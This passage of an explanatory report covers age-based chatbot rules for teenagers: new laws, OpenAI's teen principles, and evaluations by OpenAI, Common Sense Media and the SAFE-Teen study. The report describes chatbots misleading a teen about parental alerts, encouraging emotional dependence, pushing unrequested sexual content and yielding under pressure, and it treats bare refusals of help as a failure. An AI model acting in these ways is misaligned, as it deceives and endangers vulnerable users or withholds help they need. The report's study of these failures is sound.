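Excluding minors requires a company to work out who is under 18, just as running two tiers does, and a teenager it fails to identify gets the adult rules under either policy. Exclusion also gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age, since an honest answer means losing the product rather than getting a restricted version that still helps with homework. Those who are turned away may end up using a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Exclusion makes the most sense for companion products, because the simulated relationship is the suspected cause of harm and a teen mode without it would leave little to use.

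### Laws on minors and chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to narrow these choices.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026; a newer law replaces its rules on minors | Extra protections for users whom the company knows to be minors |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Determine users' ages, or protect everyone as a child |
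| New York, Article 48 | Signed 28 October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Restricted features only for users shown to be adults |
| US, GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee; not law | No AI companions for minors; age checks for all chatbot users |
| Australia, online safety codes | Cover AI chatbots since March 2026 | Keep sexual and self-harm material from children, with age checks where needed |

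California's SB 243 gave companies extra duties towards minors only when they knew a user was a minor, which rewards companies for not finding out. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), the law still became a model for bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, and consumer advocates regard it as friendly to the industry.

Under SB 1119, companies that offer companion chatbots must now use approved methods to determine users' ages or else give everyone the protections meant for children, so they no longer benefit from not knowing who is a child. The law defines companion chatbots broadly, as systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI,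 which nonetheless supported the bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

A company could satisfy SB 1119 with one strict product for everyone. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the default settings for children allow one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. A company that treats everyone as a child can lift those defaults only for users it actually knows to be adults. Most companies probably won't want to cut off adults after two hours, so in practice the law favours separate limits for children and adults. A company may also exclude children, but it must then publish a description of how it checks ages.

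New York's law covers most general chatbots as well as companions, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). A company may not provide the restricted features until it has established that the user is an adult. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* adds that a user's own word counts only if the user claims to be a minor. As with the pregnancy rule, people can place themselves in the stricter tier just by saying so. This asymmetry is sensible because a fifteen-year-old who falsely claims to be an adult would lose the protection, while an adult who lies in the other direction loses only some features.

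The law also tries to limit the harm of identifying users. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that needs no government document and keeps the user anonymous to the company. Each company must delete the information it collects for this immediately afterwards.

The GUARD Act, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley, would go further and ban AI companions for minors. Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the bill would also require all chatbots to verify users' ages. Adults who use chatbots but never companions would therefore have to prove their age. Civil liberties and privacy groups call the bill's wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

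The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and it has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another Senate proposal, which relies more on safeguards and parental controls. The House passed its own package of child-safety bills in June, and a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals in August, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

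Australia's codes treat children and adults differently on certain subjects. A child may use a general chatbot, but the company has to keep material on those subjects from them. This restricts children less than a ban on the whole product would, and an adult who never asks for such material may not have to prove their age.

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, opposes much of this. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and argues that age verification and blanket bans, borrowed from social media policy, would be ineffective. Ambrose instead proposes parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But Torney and Radesky say parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or never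 turn them on.

### Adults in crisis and the limits of age

The main objection to age-based tiers is that some adults are vulnerable too, and even a flawless age check would put them in the adult tier. NPR reports that the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in March 2026. They allege that he died by suicide after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot had also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

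The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health is more useful than one lawsuit for judging how common such cases are, though it covers the whole population and not just people who use chatbots. In 2023 about 12% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had seriously thought about suicide in the previous year, compared with 5% of adults. The rate among 18- to 25-year-olds was also about 12%. Because there are far more adults than 12- to 17-year-olds, adults made up roughly 13 million of the 16 million people affected.

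If chatbot users resembled that population, a teen mode that sorted everyone correctly would still leave about 80% of people with suicidal thoughts in the looser tier. The true share is probably somewhat lower because chatbot users tend to be young, but it would still be large. The objection is therefore correct about suicide, and it is a reason not to rely on a teen mode to deal with the problem.

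The case for a single limit is much weaker for sexual and romantic conversation. A fourteen-year-old can't consent to it as an adult can, however stable and happy they are. The limit is based on age itself, not on age as a proxy for something else. A company can therefore reasonably set different rules on romance by age while applying nearly the same rules on suicide to everyone.

OpenAI seems to have moved partly in this direction. Elgan, a critic of its teen mode, concedes that the adult version of ChatGPT already deflects conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that the teen version is only slightly stricter. An adult in crisis therefore loses less protection in the looser tier than the objection implies. But adults, unlike teens, can ask for a story that depicts a suicide, and a person at risk might present a real question as fiction.

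A company could also check what adults write for signs of distress and make its answers more cautious when it finds them. This would reach people whom an age check misses, but it means inferring someone's mental state from private conversations, and people who know the company does this may stop confiding.

Letting adults choose the stricter tier would do less harm. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme already lets people bar themselves from all licensed online gambling sites for at least six months. A similar setting for chatbots would miss anyone who doesn't recognise that they are in trouble, but it would not restrict adults who didn't choose it.

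### Whether adults should get the stricter product

Elgan would give everyone the stricter version. His main concerns are attachment and overuse. The teen version is not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user, and he argues that ChatGPT would be just as useful a source of information if the same rule applied to adults. He thinks OpenAI keeps the looser version because attached users spend more time with the product and are less likely to leave for a rival.

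Elgan cites a study by OpenAI and MIT in which heavier daily use of a chatbot was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may partly explain the heavy use. He also points to OpenAI's own estimate, published in October 2025, that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

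If the same share applies to adults, restricting all of them would affect about 666 people without such signs for every person who has them. Whether this is too restrictive depends on what the 666 lose. An adult who wants help with a tax return loses almost nothing if the chatbot stops implying that it has feelings, but someone who uses it for romantic fiction loses much more if it refuses to write any.

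The usual reply is that adults should decide for themselves. Altman has said his company's principle is to treat adult users like adults. Blackmun's opinion gives this some support by analogy. If women may choose a job that could endanger a future child, it is hard to see why they may not choose a conversation whose risks fall mainly on themselves. Adults also know things about their own lives that a company does not. A flirtatious chatbot might be a harmless amusement for one person and a substitute for friends for another.

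This reply is persuasive for features that adults ask for, but much less so for features that nobody requested. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday hasn't chosen to be flattered, and most people don't know that a company could reduce the flattery. A company could give adults the safer settings by default and let them switch individual features back on. That would address much of Elgan's complaint and still leave adults in control. It might also reduce the company's income, so the company's willingness to do it would be a fair test of his claim about its motives.

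### Where the comparison with pollutants fails

Using a chatbot is voluntary, unlike breathing lead, but users don't choose what the chatbot says. NPR describes chat logs in which Character.AI's chatbots introduced sexual content that a 13-year-old girl, who later died by suicide, had not asked for. At first she told them she would like them to stop. Use also becomes less voluntary once a person is dependent on the product.

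Unlike a stricter limit on lead, a stricter limit on a chatbot can harm the child it is meant to protect, as can a stricter limit on eating fish. J, who used to run youth policy at Meta, gives the example of a teenager who tells a chatbot that they are lonely. If the chatbot flatly refuses to discuss it, the teenager may look for comfort somewhere riskier. A warm reply that encourages them to see other people may do some good.

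The largest difference is that a chatbot can adapt to each person, while a regulator has to predict how a fixed concentration of lead will affect millions of people. A chatbot can change its next answer when someone mentions a bereavement, without assigning them to a tier. In principle, every user could have their own limit, which would make age groups unnecessary. But this depends on the software detecting who is vulnerable. The same ability can also cause harm, because a chatbot that has a record of someone's troubles can use it to keep them talking.

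New York's law deals with that danger by restricting memory. According to Legal 500's summary, a chatbot may not use what a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. That should make it harder for a product to exploit a teenager's worries. Read literally, the rule would also prevent a chatbot from taking into account that the teenager was suicidal the day before.

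## Writing stricter AI rules for teenagers and testing them

A company that sets stricter rules for teenagers has to choose which subjects to restrict and how the chatbot should respond when a teenager raises one. OpenAI is a useful example because it has published much of its reasoning and others have tested the result.

### What changes for a teenager

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17. The Model Spec is the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. The principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and favour help from people offline. They also ask ChatGPT to be clear about what teenagers can expect from it and to avoid talking down to them. They call for extra care with:

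- suicide and self-harm
- romantic or sexualised role-play
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and drugs
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret

In January 2026 OpenAI said it would also use age prediction to apply the teen rules. Its help page, quoted in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, lists graphic violence, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off.

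ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, is a collection of settings, instructions and filters, not a separate model. OpenAI says the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also has a study mode that leads students through problems with hints and questions, and a parent or teenager can choose hours when this mode is on by default. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder.

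The rules on romance show how the adult and teen tiers differ. An adult may ask ChatGPT to flirt, but OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a filter meant to keep graphic erotica from reaching any user. For teenagers, the ban also covers sexual role-play that is neither graphic nor explicit. The teen rule therefore concerns the kind of relationship the chatbot acts out, while the adult rule is mostly about how explicit the words are.

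The rule that only adults may ask for suicide in fiction works more like an ordinary stricter limit. The GPT-5.6 system card's examples of subjects with stricter limits for teenagers are sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. Self-harm is not among them, which fits Elgan's observation that the two tiers already treat it much alike.

In March 2026 OpenAI released written teen policies that other developers can use with its filtering software. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI concedes that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection or make filters block too much.

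Other companies have set different limits. In August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to point them to expert help instead. It later used the PG-13 film rating to guide what its AI should say to them. When Google opened its chatbot to teenagers in 2023, it emphasised blocks on content about illegal or age-restricted substances, and tools for checking facts. Meta's rule on distress is simpler to enforce than OpenAI's, but it cuts the conversation short for a teenager who wants to talk.

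### The developmental case for stricter rules

The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that children need contact with other people to develop socially, psychologically and even biologically. He thinks AI tools might benefit them if balanced with that contact. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes the paediatrician Jenny Radesky, who says teenagers are at an age when "feeling understood and belonging are powerfully rewarding". She argues that a chatbot that always agrees is easier to talk to than a friend. Common Sense Media adds that friendships teach teenagers to cope with disagreement and disappointment, which they can't practise with a companion that is never tired or hurt.

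These reasons are plausible, but there is little evidence on how much harm is involved. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that some teenagers form attachments to AI companions, but that nobody knows how common this is or what effect it has. The ban on implied feelings is therefore more like an uncertainty factor than a measured threshold. OpenAI doesn't know how much friendly talk would harm a fourteen-year-old, so it allows for the possibility that a small amount would.

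Evans's association wants more protection for younger users on developmental grounds, but the teen tier applies the same rules to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Common Sense Media compared accounts registered at those two ages and found no detectable difference in language, complexity or subjects. A limit suited to a 13-year-old is probably too strict for a 17-year-old. In at least one respect, though, ChatGPT suits older teenagers better than younger ones. After the August launch, its answers to a set of mental-health prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts needed roughly a tenth-grade reading level, up from eighth grade, while most American 13-year-olds are in seventh or eighth grade.

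### Refusing, answering with care and involving an adult

When a teenager raises a restricted subject, a chatbot can refuse, give a more careful answer or direct them to a person who can help. It can also combine these, for example by declining to give details about drugs, explaining the dangers and suggesting a doctor.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, argue that a bare refusal can itself harm a teenager who was looking for help. They built a system that rewrites bad replies before the user sees them:

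- A classifier assigns the teenager's message to one of five subjects, such as self-harm or substance use.
- The chatbot drafts a reply, and software checks whether it is unsafe or a refusal.
- If it is either, a language model rewrites it under rules for that subject. For self-harm, it removes any details of methods, acknowledges the person's distress and encourages them to seek support.
- Any other reply goes through unchanged.

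The researchers tried this on 513 prompts and four fairly small language models. Of the 2,052 original replies, 237 were refusals and 25 were unsafe. Rewriting turned 177 of these 262 replies into safe ones that were not refusals. The success rate was highest for abusive or hostile language, at 85%, and lowest for risky or illegal behaviour, at 62%. For self-harm, 21 of 29 rewrites succeeded.

Rewriting every reply worked less well than rewriting only the bad ones, leaving 15 unsafe replies and 187 refusals compared with 8 and 77. Llama 3.1 refused 17% of prompts on its own but 25% when every reply was rewritten.

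Refusals outnumbered unsafe answers by 237 to 25, and An and colleagues conclude that refusals were the main failure. Comparing the counts treats every failure as equally bad. If one unsafe answer does as much harm as ten refusals, the unsafe answers did slightly more harm in total. Some of the refusals may also have been right, since a few requests should be refused. The study covers single replies and used AI models to judge their quality. It checked for unsafe content with a general-purpose filter, though An and colleagues criticise such filters for overlooking what teenagers need.

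Refusals without guidance also appear in research on younger children. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 language models. When nothing showed that the user was a child, 84% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Across all subjects, giving a model the user's age raised its average score by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. How well a chatbot meets a child's needs may therefore depend in large part on whether it has information about the user's age.

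A rule that sends every child to their parents is safe for most children but dangerous for some of those who most need help, because a parent may be the cause of the problem. Arif and colleagues separately examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be hurting the child. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third clearly recommended someone outside the situation.

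### OpenAI's own test scores

The GPT-5.6 system card, published on 6 August 2026, was the first in which OpenAI reported separate tests of its teen rules. The company took difficult examples from real use, some of them attempts to trick the model, and measured the share of replies that did not break the rules.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
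| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Graphic violence | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

Even the newer model broke the rules on eating disorders in about one in five replies. OpenAI warns that these cases are deliberately hard and are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use. It runs its tests of forbidden content on the model alone, without the extra filters that protect users in the product.

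OpenAI also states that none of the differences between the models is statistically significant. A rise from 63.5% to 80.8% would normally be significant with about 50 independent examples per model, so the test sets may be quite small. The apparent improvement on eating disorders is therefore encouraging but uncertain.

These scores also leave out much of what a teenager in distress needs. They measure whether a reply contains something forbidden. A reply to a suicidal teenager that contained nothing forbidden would apparently count as a success even if it didn't mention anyone who could help.

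OpenAI presented the August scores as the start of regular reporting. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists system cards for several newer models, including a GPT-6 Luna update dated 29 October 2026, so the GPT-5.6 figures are for an older model.

### Common Sense Media's before-and-after test

Common Sense Media published its assessment of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. It tested teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August, before the new teen mode arrived, and repeated the prompts between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds included more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each.

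Of these, 390 distinct prompts concerned mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers recorded what ChatGPT offered on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
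| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

The fall in hotline mentions varied widely by topic. They dropped from 63% to 3% of replies about depression, but only from 88% to 77% of replies about suicide and self-harm. Replies about substance use improved, with hotline mentions rising from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT pointed users to crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the psychiatrists thought none of those prompts called for them.

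Before the launch, nearly every ChatGPT reply to the 201 prompts also contained at least one question, compared with only 13% afterwards. The questions often checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger. A doctor would ask such questions because the answers can change their view of what a patient needs.

ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role-play in the tests, before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of the advice was sound and some of it was better than before. ChatGPT followed the violence rule less consistently, sometimes saying it would not play a violent scene and then playing it.

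The ban on implied feelings seems to have changed very little. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship and growing up from accounts registered to users aged 13 and 17, and most answers were nearly the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT still claimed to have a favourite colour. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It was much more likely to suggest talking to an adult when the risk came from another person than when it came from the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

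Common Sense Media also objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me", which it says imply feelings. Most people would not read OpenAI's rule this strictly, and doing so could discourage a teenager who has just admitted to self-harm and may need some warmth to keep talking. Most people also use such phrases without thinking about what they imply. A company could first remove the invented hobbies and favourite colours, which nobody in distress needs.

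The study features were easy to avoid. During study hours set by a parent, 43% of replies to the 13-year-old's account included a pop-up with an option to show the answer. With Study mode off, a reminder about it appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% before the launch. Teenagers could also get around the hours parents set. These failures are less serious than missed crises, but they affected most or all of the runs.

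### How much the before-and-after test can prove

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until independent tests show that the protections work. Serious failures can decide the rating regardless of good performance elsewhere. ChatGPT fell short of a 95% standard for responding to crises in three areas: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

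Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says the organization puts vigilance ahead of precision because a missed crisis can be fatal. The 95% standard resembles EPA's 1978 decision about what share of children to protect, since both allow some to go unprotected. But the standard measures only missed crises. A chatbot that added a hotline number to every reply, even to questions about ADHD, would easily pass, although teenagers might soon stop reading the number.

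The fall in hotline mentions also may not mean that the replies got worse, because for many teenagers with depression a doctor may be a better source of help than a hotline. The share of replies with any of the three kinds of resource fell by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance with 201 prompts. More replies encouraged the teenager to tell an adult. The more solid finding is that about a quarter of the replies offered no crisis resource, both before and after the launch.

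The test also can't show that teen mode caused the changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the new settings from those of any change to the underlying model between the two rounds. A large change began on 6 August, in the middle of the first round, when OpenAI started replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6. On one of OpenAI's health tests, the new model's answers were about a fifth shorter. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, though OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The new model could explain some of the shorter and less urgent replies. It makes no difference to a teenager in a crisis which change was responsible, but OpenAI needs to know in order to fix the problem.

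Common Sense Media did not measure how closely its reviewers agreed. All its accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and adult testers played the teenagers. Technology companies, including the makers of some products it assesses, fund part of its work, and it advised OpenAI on the teen policies for developers. The rating gives no sign that these ties softened its judgement. A group that campaigns for child safety also has some reason to publicise alarming results, and Fowler, who writes about the findings, was part of the team that produced them. The psychiatrists marked the 201 prompts in advance, which is a good safeguard because nobody could adjust the standard after seeing ChatGPT's answers.

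### Parental alerts

Common Sense Media also tested what would make ChatGPT alert a parent. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and held conversations that included explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert.

The main mental-health tests, which ran for weeks on other accounts, produced four alerts. Of the two before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on their subjects, but neither showed when the conversation took place. Common Sense Media inferred that the system responds to a build-up of worrying conversations rather than to the severity of a single one.

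OpenAI replied that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help page to mention this. The testers then found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation, but it does not report how many accounts were in each group. If only two or three had been linked for more than three hours, the absence of alerts is weaker evidence. The accounts that did produce alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked for longer, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of a long history from the effect of a longer link.

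Even by OpenAI's description, a parent who links accounts during a crisis gets no warning for the first few hours, when they may most want one. Teenagers can unlink their account at any time, and parents get no alerts if the accounts are never linked. OpenAI announced alerts for eating disorders on 18 August, but they did not start until 10 September.

A more sensitive alert would catch more crises, but it might also discourage teenagers from mentioning them. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear a professional will tell their parents what they say. An alert could also endanger a teenager with a violent parent. These risks give OpenAI a reason to keep alerts rare, but not to mislead teenagers about them. In one test, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact the parents, although alerts were on.

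### The same teen rules in eighteen chatbots

Common Sense Media compared two versions of ChatGPT's teen experience. Its teen accounts were already under the Under-18 Principles before August, so the results do not show how those principles compare with having no teen rules. SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, comes closer to that comparison. In it, Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots with and without an added instruction that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and set out rules derived from OpenAI's principles. The instruction asked the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, encourage support from trusted people, and offer safer alternatives when it refused a request.

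Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote 106 scenarios. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and another scored the chatbots on 22 safety criteria. The researchers also branched conversations at certain points so that, for example, the teenager accepted a suggestion to seek help in one copy and declined it in another.

The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it, but the improvement was very uneven. Both rates are higher than a teenager would see in one conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario.

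| Criterion | Failure rate without the teen instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction worked best where it named something the chatbot should avoid. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, which a chatbot has to notice for itself. When self-harm came up, the failure rate also stayed at about 75%. Even for emotional dependence, the gain is smaller than it appears from the first two figures, because many replies moved only from failing to partly meeting the standard. The share that fully met it rose from about 4% to 18%.

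The chatbots also tended to give way under pressure. When a teenager pushed back after the chatbot set a limit, the failure rate for mental-health diagnosis rose by about 12 percentage points without the instruction and about 10 with it. The instruction made a much larger difference when a teenager declined outside help, which raised the failure rate for dependence by 17.6 points without the instruction and only 1.6 with it.

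Without the instruction, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%. With the instruction, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest, at 7.5%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had the highest, at 43.6%. The models were tested through developers' connections, without the filters, alerts and age checks of the companies' own apps, so these figures do not rank the teen modes. They are still relevant to Common Sense Media's demand that OpenAI shut teenagers out, because they show that some of the alternatives failed much more often.

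The scoring is good enough to detect large differences but not small ones. When at least two of three clinicians agreed, the AI judge matched them 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. Its agreement with the clinicians on the quality of replies was only moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, based on 58 cases. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic.

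Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some chatbots record before they reply. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but left out some of the steps the situation called for, 58% failed. When it included every required step, 14% failed. Part of the difference arises because easier cases are easier to plan for, but the results suggest that a teen rule should name the steps a chatbot must take as well as the dangers it should look for.

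Sometimes a chatbot identified the risk but still skipped or postponed a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Respecting a refusal is often right when a seventeen-year-old doesn't want to see a counsellor about exam stress. But when a teenager may be suicidal, the chatbot needs to bring up getting help again, perhaps by suggesting a different person to talk to.

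## Sorting users by age and choosing the cut-off

In most tests of teen rules, the chatbot had the user's age from the start, either from the account or from an added instruction. In ordinary use, the company has to find out the user's age.

### Ways to learn a user's age

The cheapest way for a company to sort users by age is to ask for their date of birth, but a twelve-year-old can enter an earlier year. A company can also estimate age from how someone uses the product or from a photo of their face. An identity document is the most accurate evidence if it is genuine and belongs to the user, but requiring one burdens adults the most, and some people don't have one.

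Australia's government paid for a trial of more than 60 age assurance technologies from 48 suppliers. Its *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* distinguishes three methods. Verification matches a user with documents, estimation uses physical features such as a face, and inference uses information a company already has. OpenAI's age prediction is a kind of inference. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* groups it with the software YouTube runs on its viewers.

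J argues that age prediction matters more for ChatGPT than for most platforms. People can start using ChatGPT without passing an app-store gate or credit-card check, so prediction is the first safeguard.

### How OpenAI predicts and checks age

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced the plan in September 2025 and warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. Like Altman, it made the under-18 rules the default when a user's age was in doubt, and it promised adults a way to prove their age. The rollout began four months later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the default slightly more loosely, as "a safer experience".

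The software looks at the age of the account, the hours of use, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override a stated date of birth, and it can change, so someone who has used the adult version for a year may move into teen mode. They keep their account and receive an email asking them to verify their age.

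An outside company, Persona, handles the check. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. Persona compares the document's photo with the selfie and reads the date of birth from the document. OpenAI calls all of this verification, but a selfie without a document yields only another estimate of age, so some teenagers will pass and some adults will fail. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so a seventeen-year-old who passes the selfie check by mistake may never face another check.

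### Deriving the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that the user is under 18, A the cost of wrongly restricting an adult, and T the cost of wrongly exposing a teenager to the adult rules. Each choice has an expected cost:

- Teen mode: (1 − p) × A
- Adult tier: p × T

Teen mode is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, that is, when (1 − p) × A < p × T. Rearranging gives the cut-off:

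- Place the account in teen mode if p > A ÷ (A + T)

If exposing a teenager is ten times as bad as restricting an adult, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If it is five times as bad, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. When the company knows nothing about a user, its best estimate of the chance that the user is under 18 is the share of all users who are. If that share is 11%, the company would restrict the user with the 9% cut-off but not with the 17% one.

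| Cost of a missed teen compared with a misclassified adult | Cut-off | Where an unknown user goes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Adult tier |
| 5 times | 17% | Adult tier |
| 10 times | 9% | Teen mode |
| 20 times | 5% | Teen mode |
| 100 times | 1% | Teen mode |

The switch comes at a ratio of about eight because there are about eight adults for every teenager. The 19 losses in the invented population came from the same arithmetic, with 19 typical people for every sensitive one. If OpenAI's default puts an account with no useful information into teen mode, the company is acting as if missing a teen is at least eight times as bad as misclassifying an adult. It has not published a ratio and may not have chosen one explicitly.

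Nobody has measured A, the harm of restricting an adult, or T, the harm of missing a teen, and both depend on the product. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults would have raised T, because a missed teen could have seen more, and so called for a lower cut-off. An easy appeal reduces A. If sending a selfie halves A for most misclassified adults, a T-to-A ratio of 10 becomes 20 for them, and the cut-off falls from 9% to about 5%. Adults who can't or won't send a selfie stay restricted, so the appeal doesn't reduce A for them.

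A company could also use a different cut-off for each feature. A teenager drawn into sexual role-play may suffer serious harm, while an adult who never asks for role-play loses nothing if it is turned off. The same adult might mind a lot if the chatbot kept suggesting Study mode. The company could therefore turn off role-play when the estimated chance that a user is a minor reaches 5%, but suggest Study mode only when it reaches 50%. OpenAI applies its teen settings as a bundle, which is simpler to explain to parents but applies the same cut-off to harms of very different sizes.

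The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Among accounts that the software puts at 10%, one in ten users should be under 18. This is hard to check because the teenagers who matter most have lied about their age. Appeals don't help much, because misclassified adults complain and prove their age, while missed teenagers have good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from the rollout to improve the system. If most of that feedback comes from misclassified adults, it will tend to push the company towards missing more teenagers.

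### Counting both kinds of error

OpenAI's announcement and help page give neither the share of teenagers the system misses nor the share of adults it misclassifies. The only public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on the company's plans for an adult mode. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal found that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same 12%. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof.

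There is no figure for the other error, placing adults in teen mode, so the calculation below assumes that it affects 5% of adults. It also assumes 800 million adult users, which is about right for the middle of 2026. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users of all ages in January, according to ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*, and more than a billion by September.

- Missed teens: 12% × 100 million = 12 million
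- Misclassified adults: 5% × 800 million = 40 million
- Adults as a share of everyone in teen mode: 40 ÷ (88 + 40) ≈ 31%

Adults would make up almost a third of the users in teen mode even if the system classified 95% of adults correctly, because adults far outnumber teens. If the system misclassified 1% of adults instead of the assumed 5%, their share would be about 8%, and at 10% it would be nearly half.

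The table compares the settings above with two invented cut-offs, and adds up the total cost in millions of misclassified adults.

| Setting | Missed teens | Misclassified adults | Cost if T is 5 times A | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
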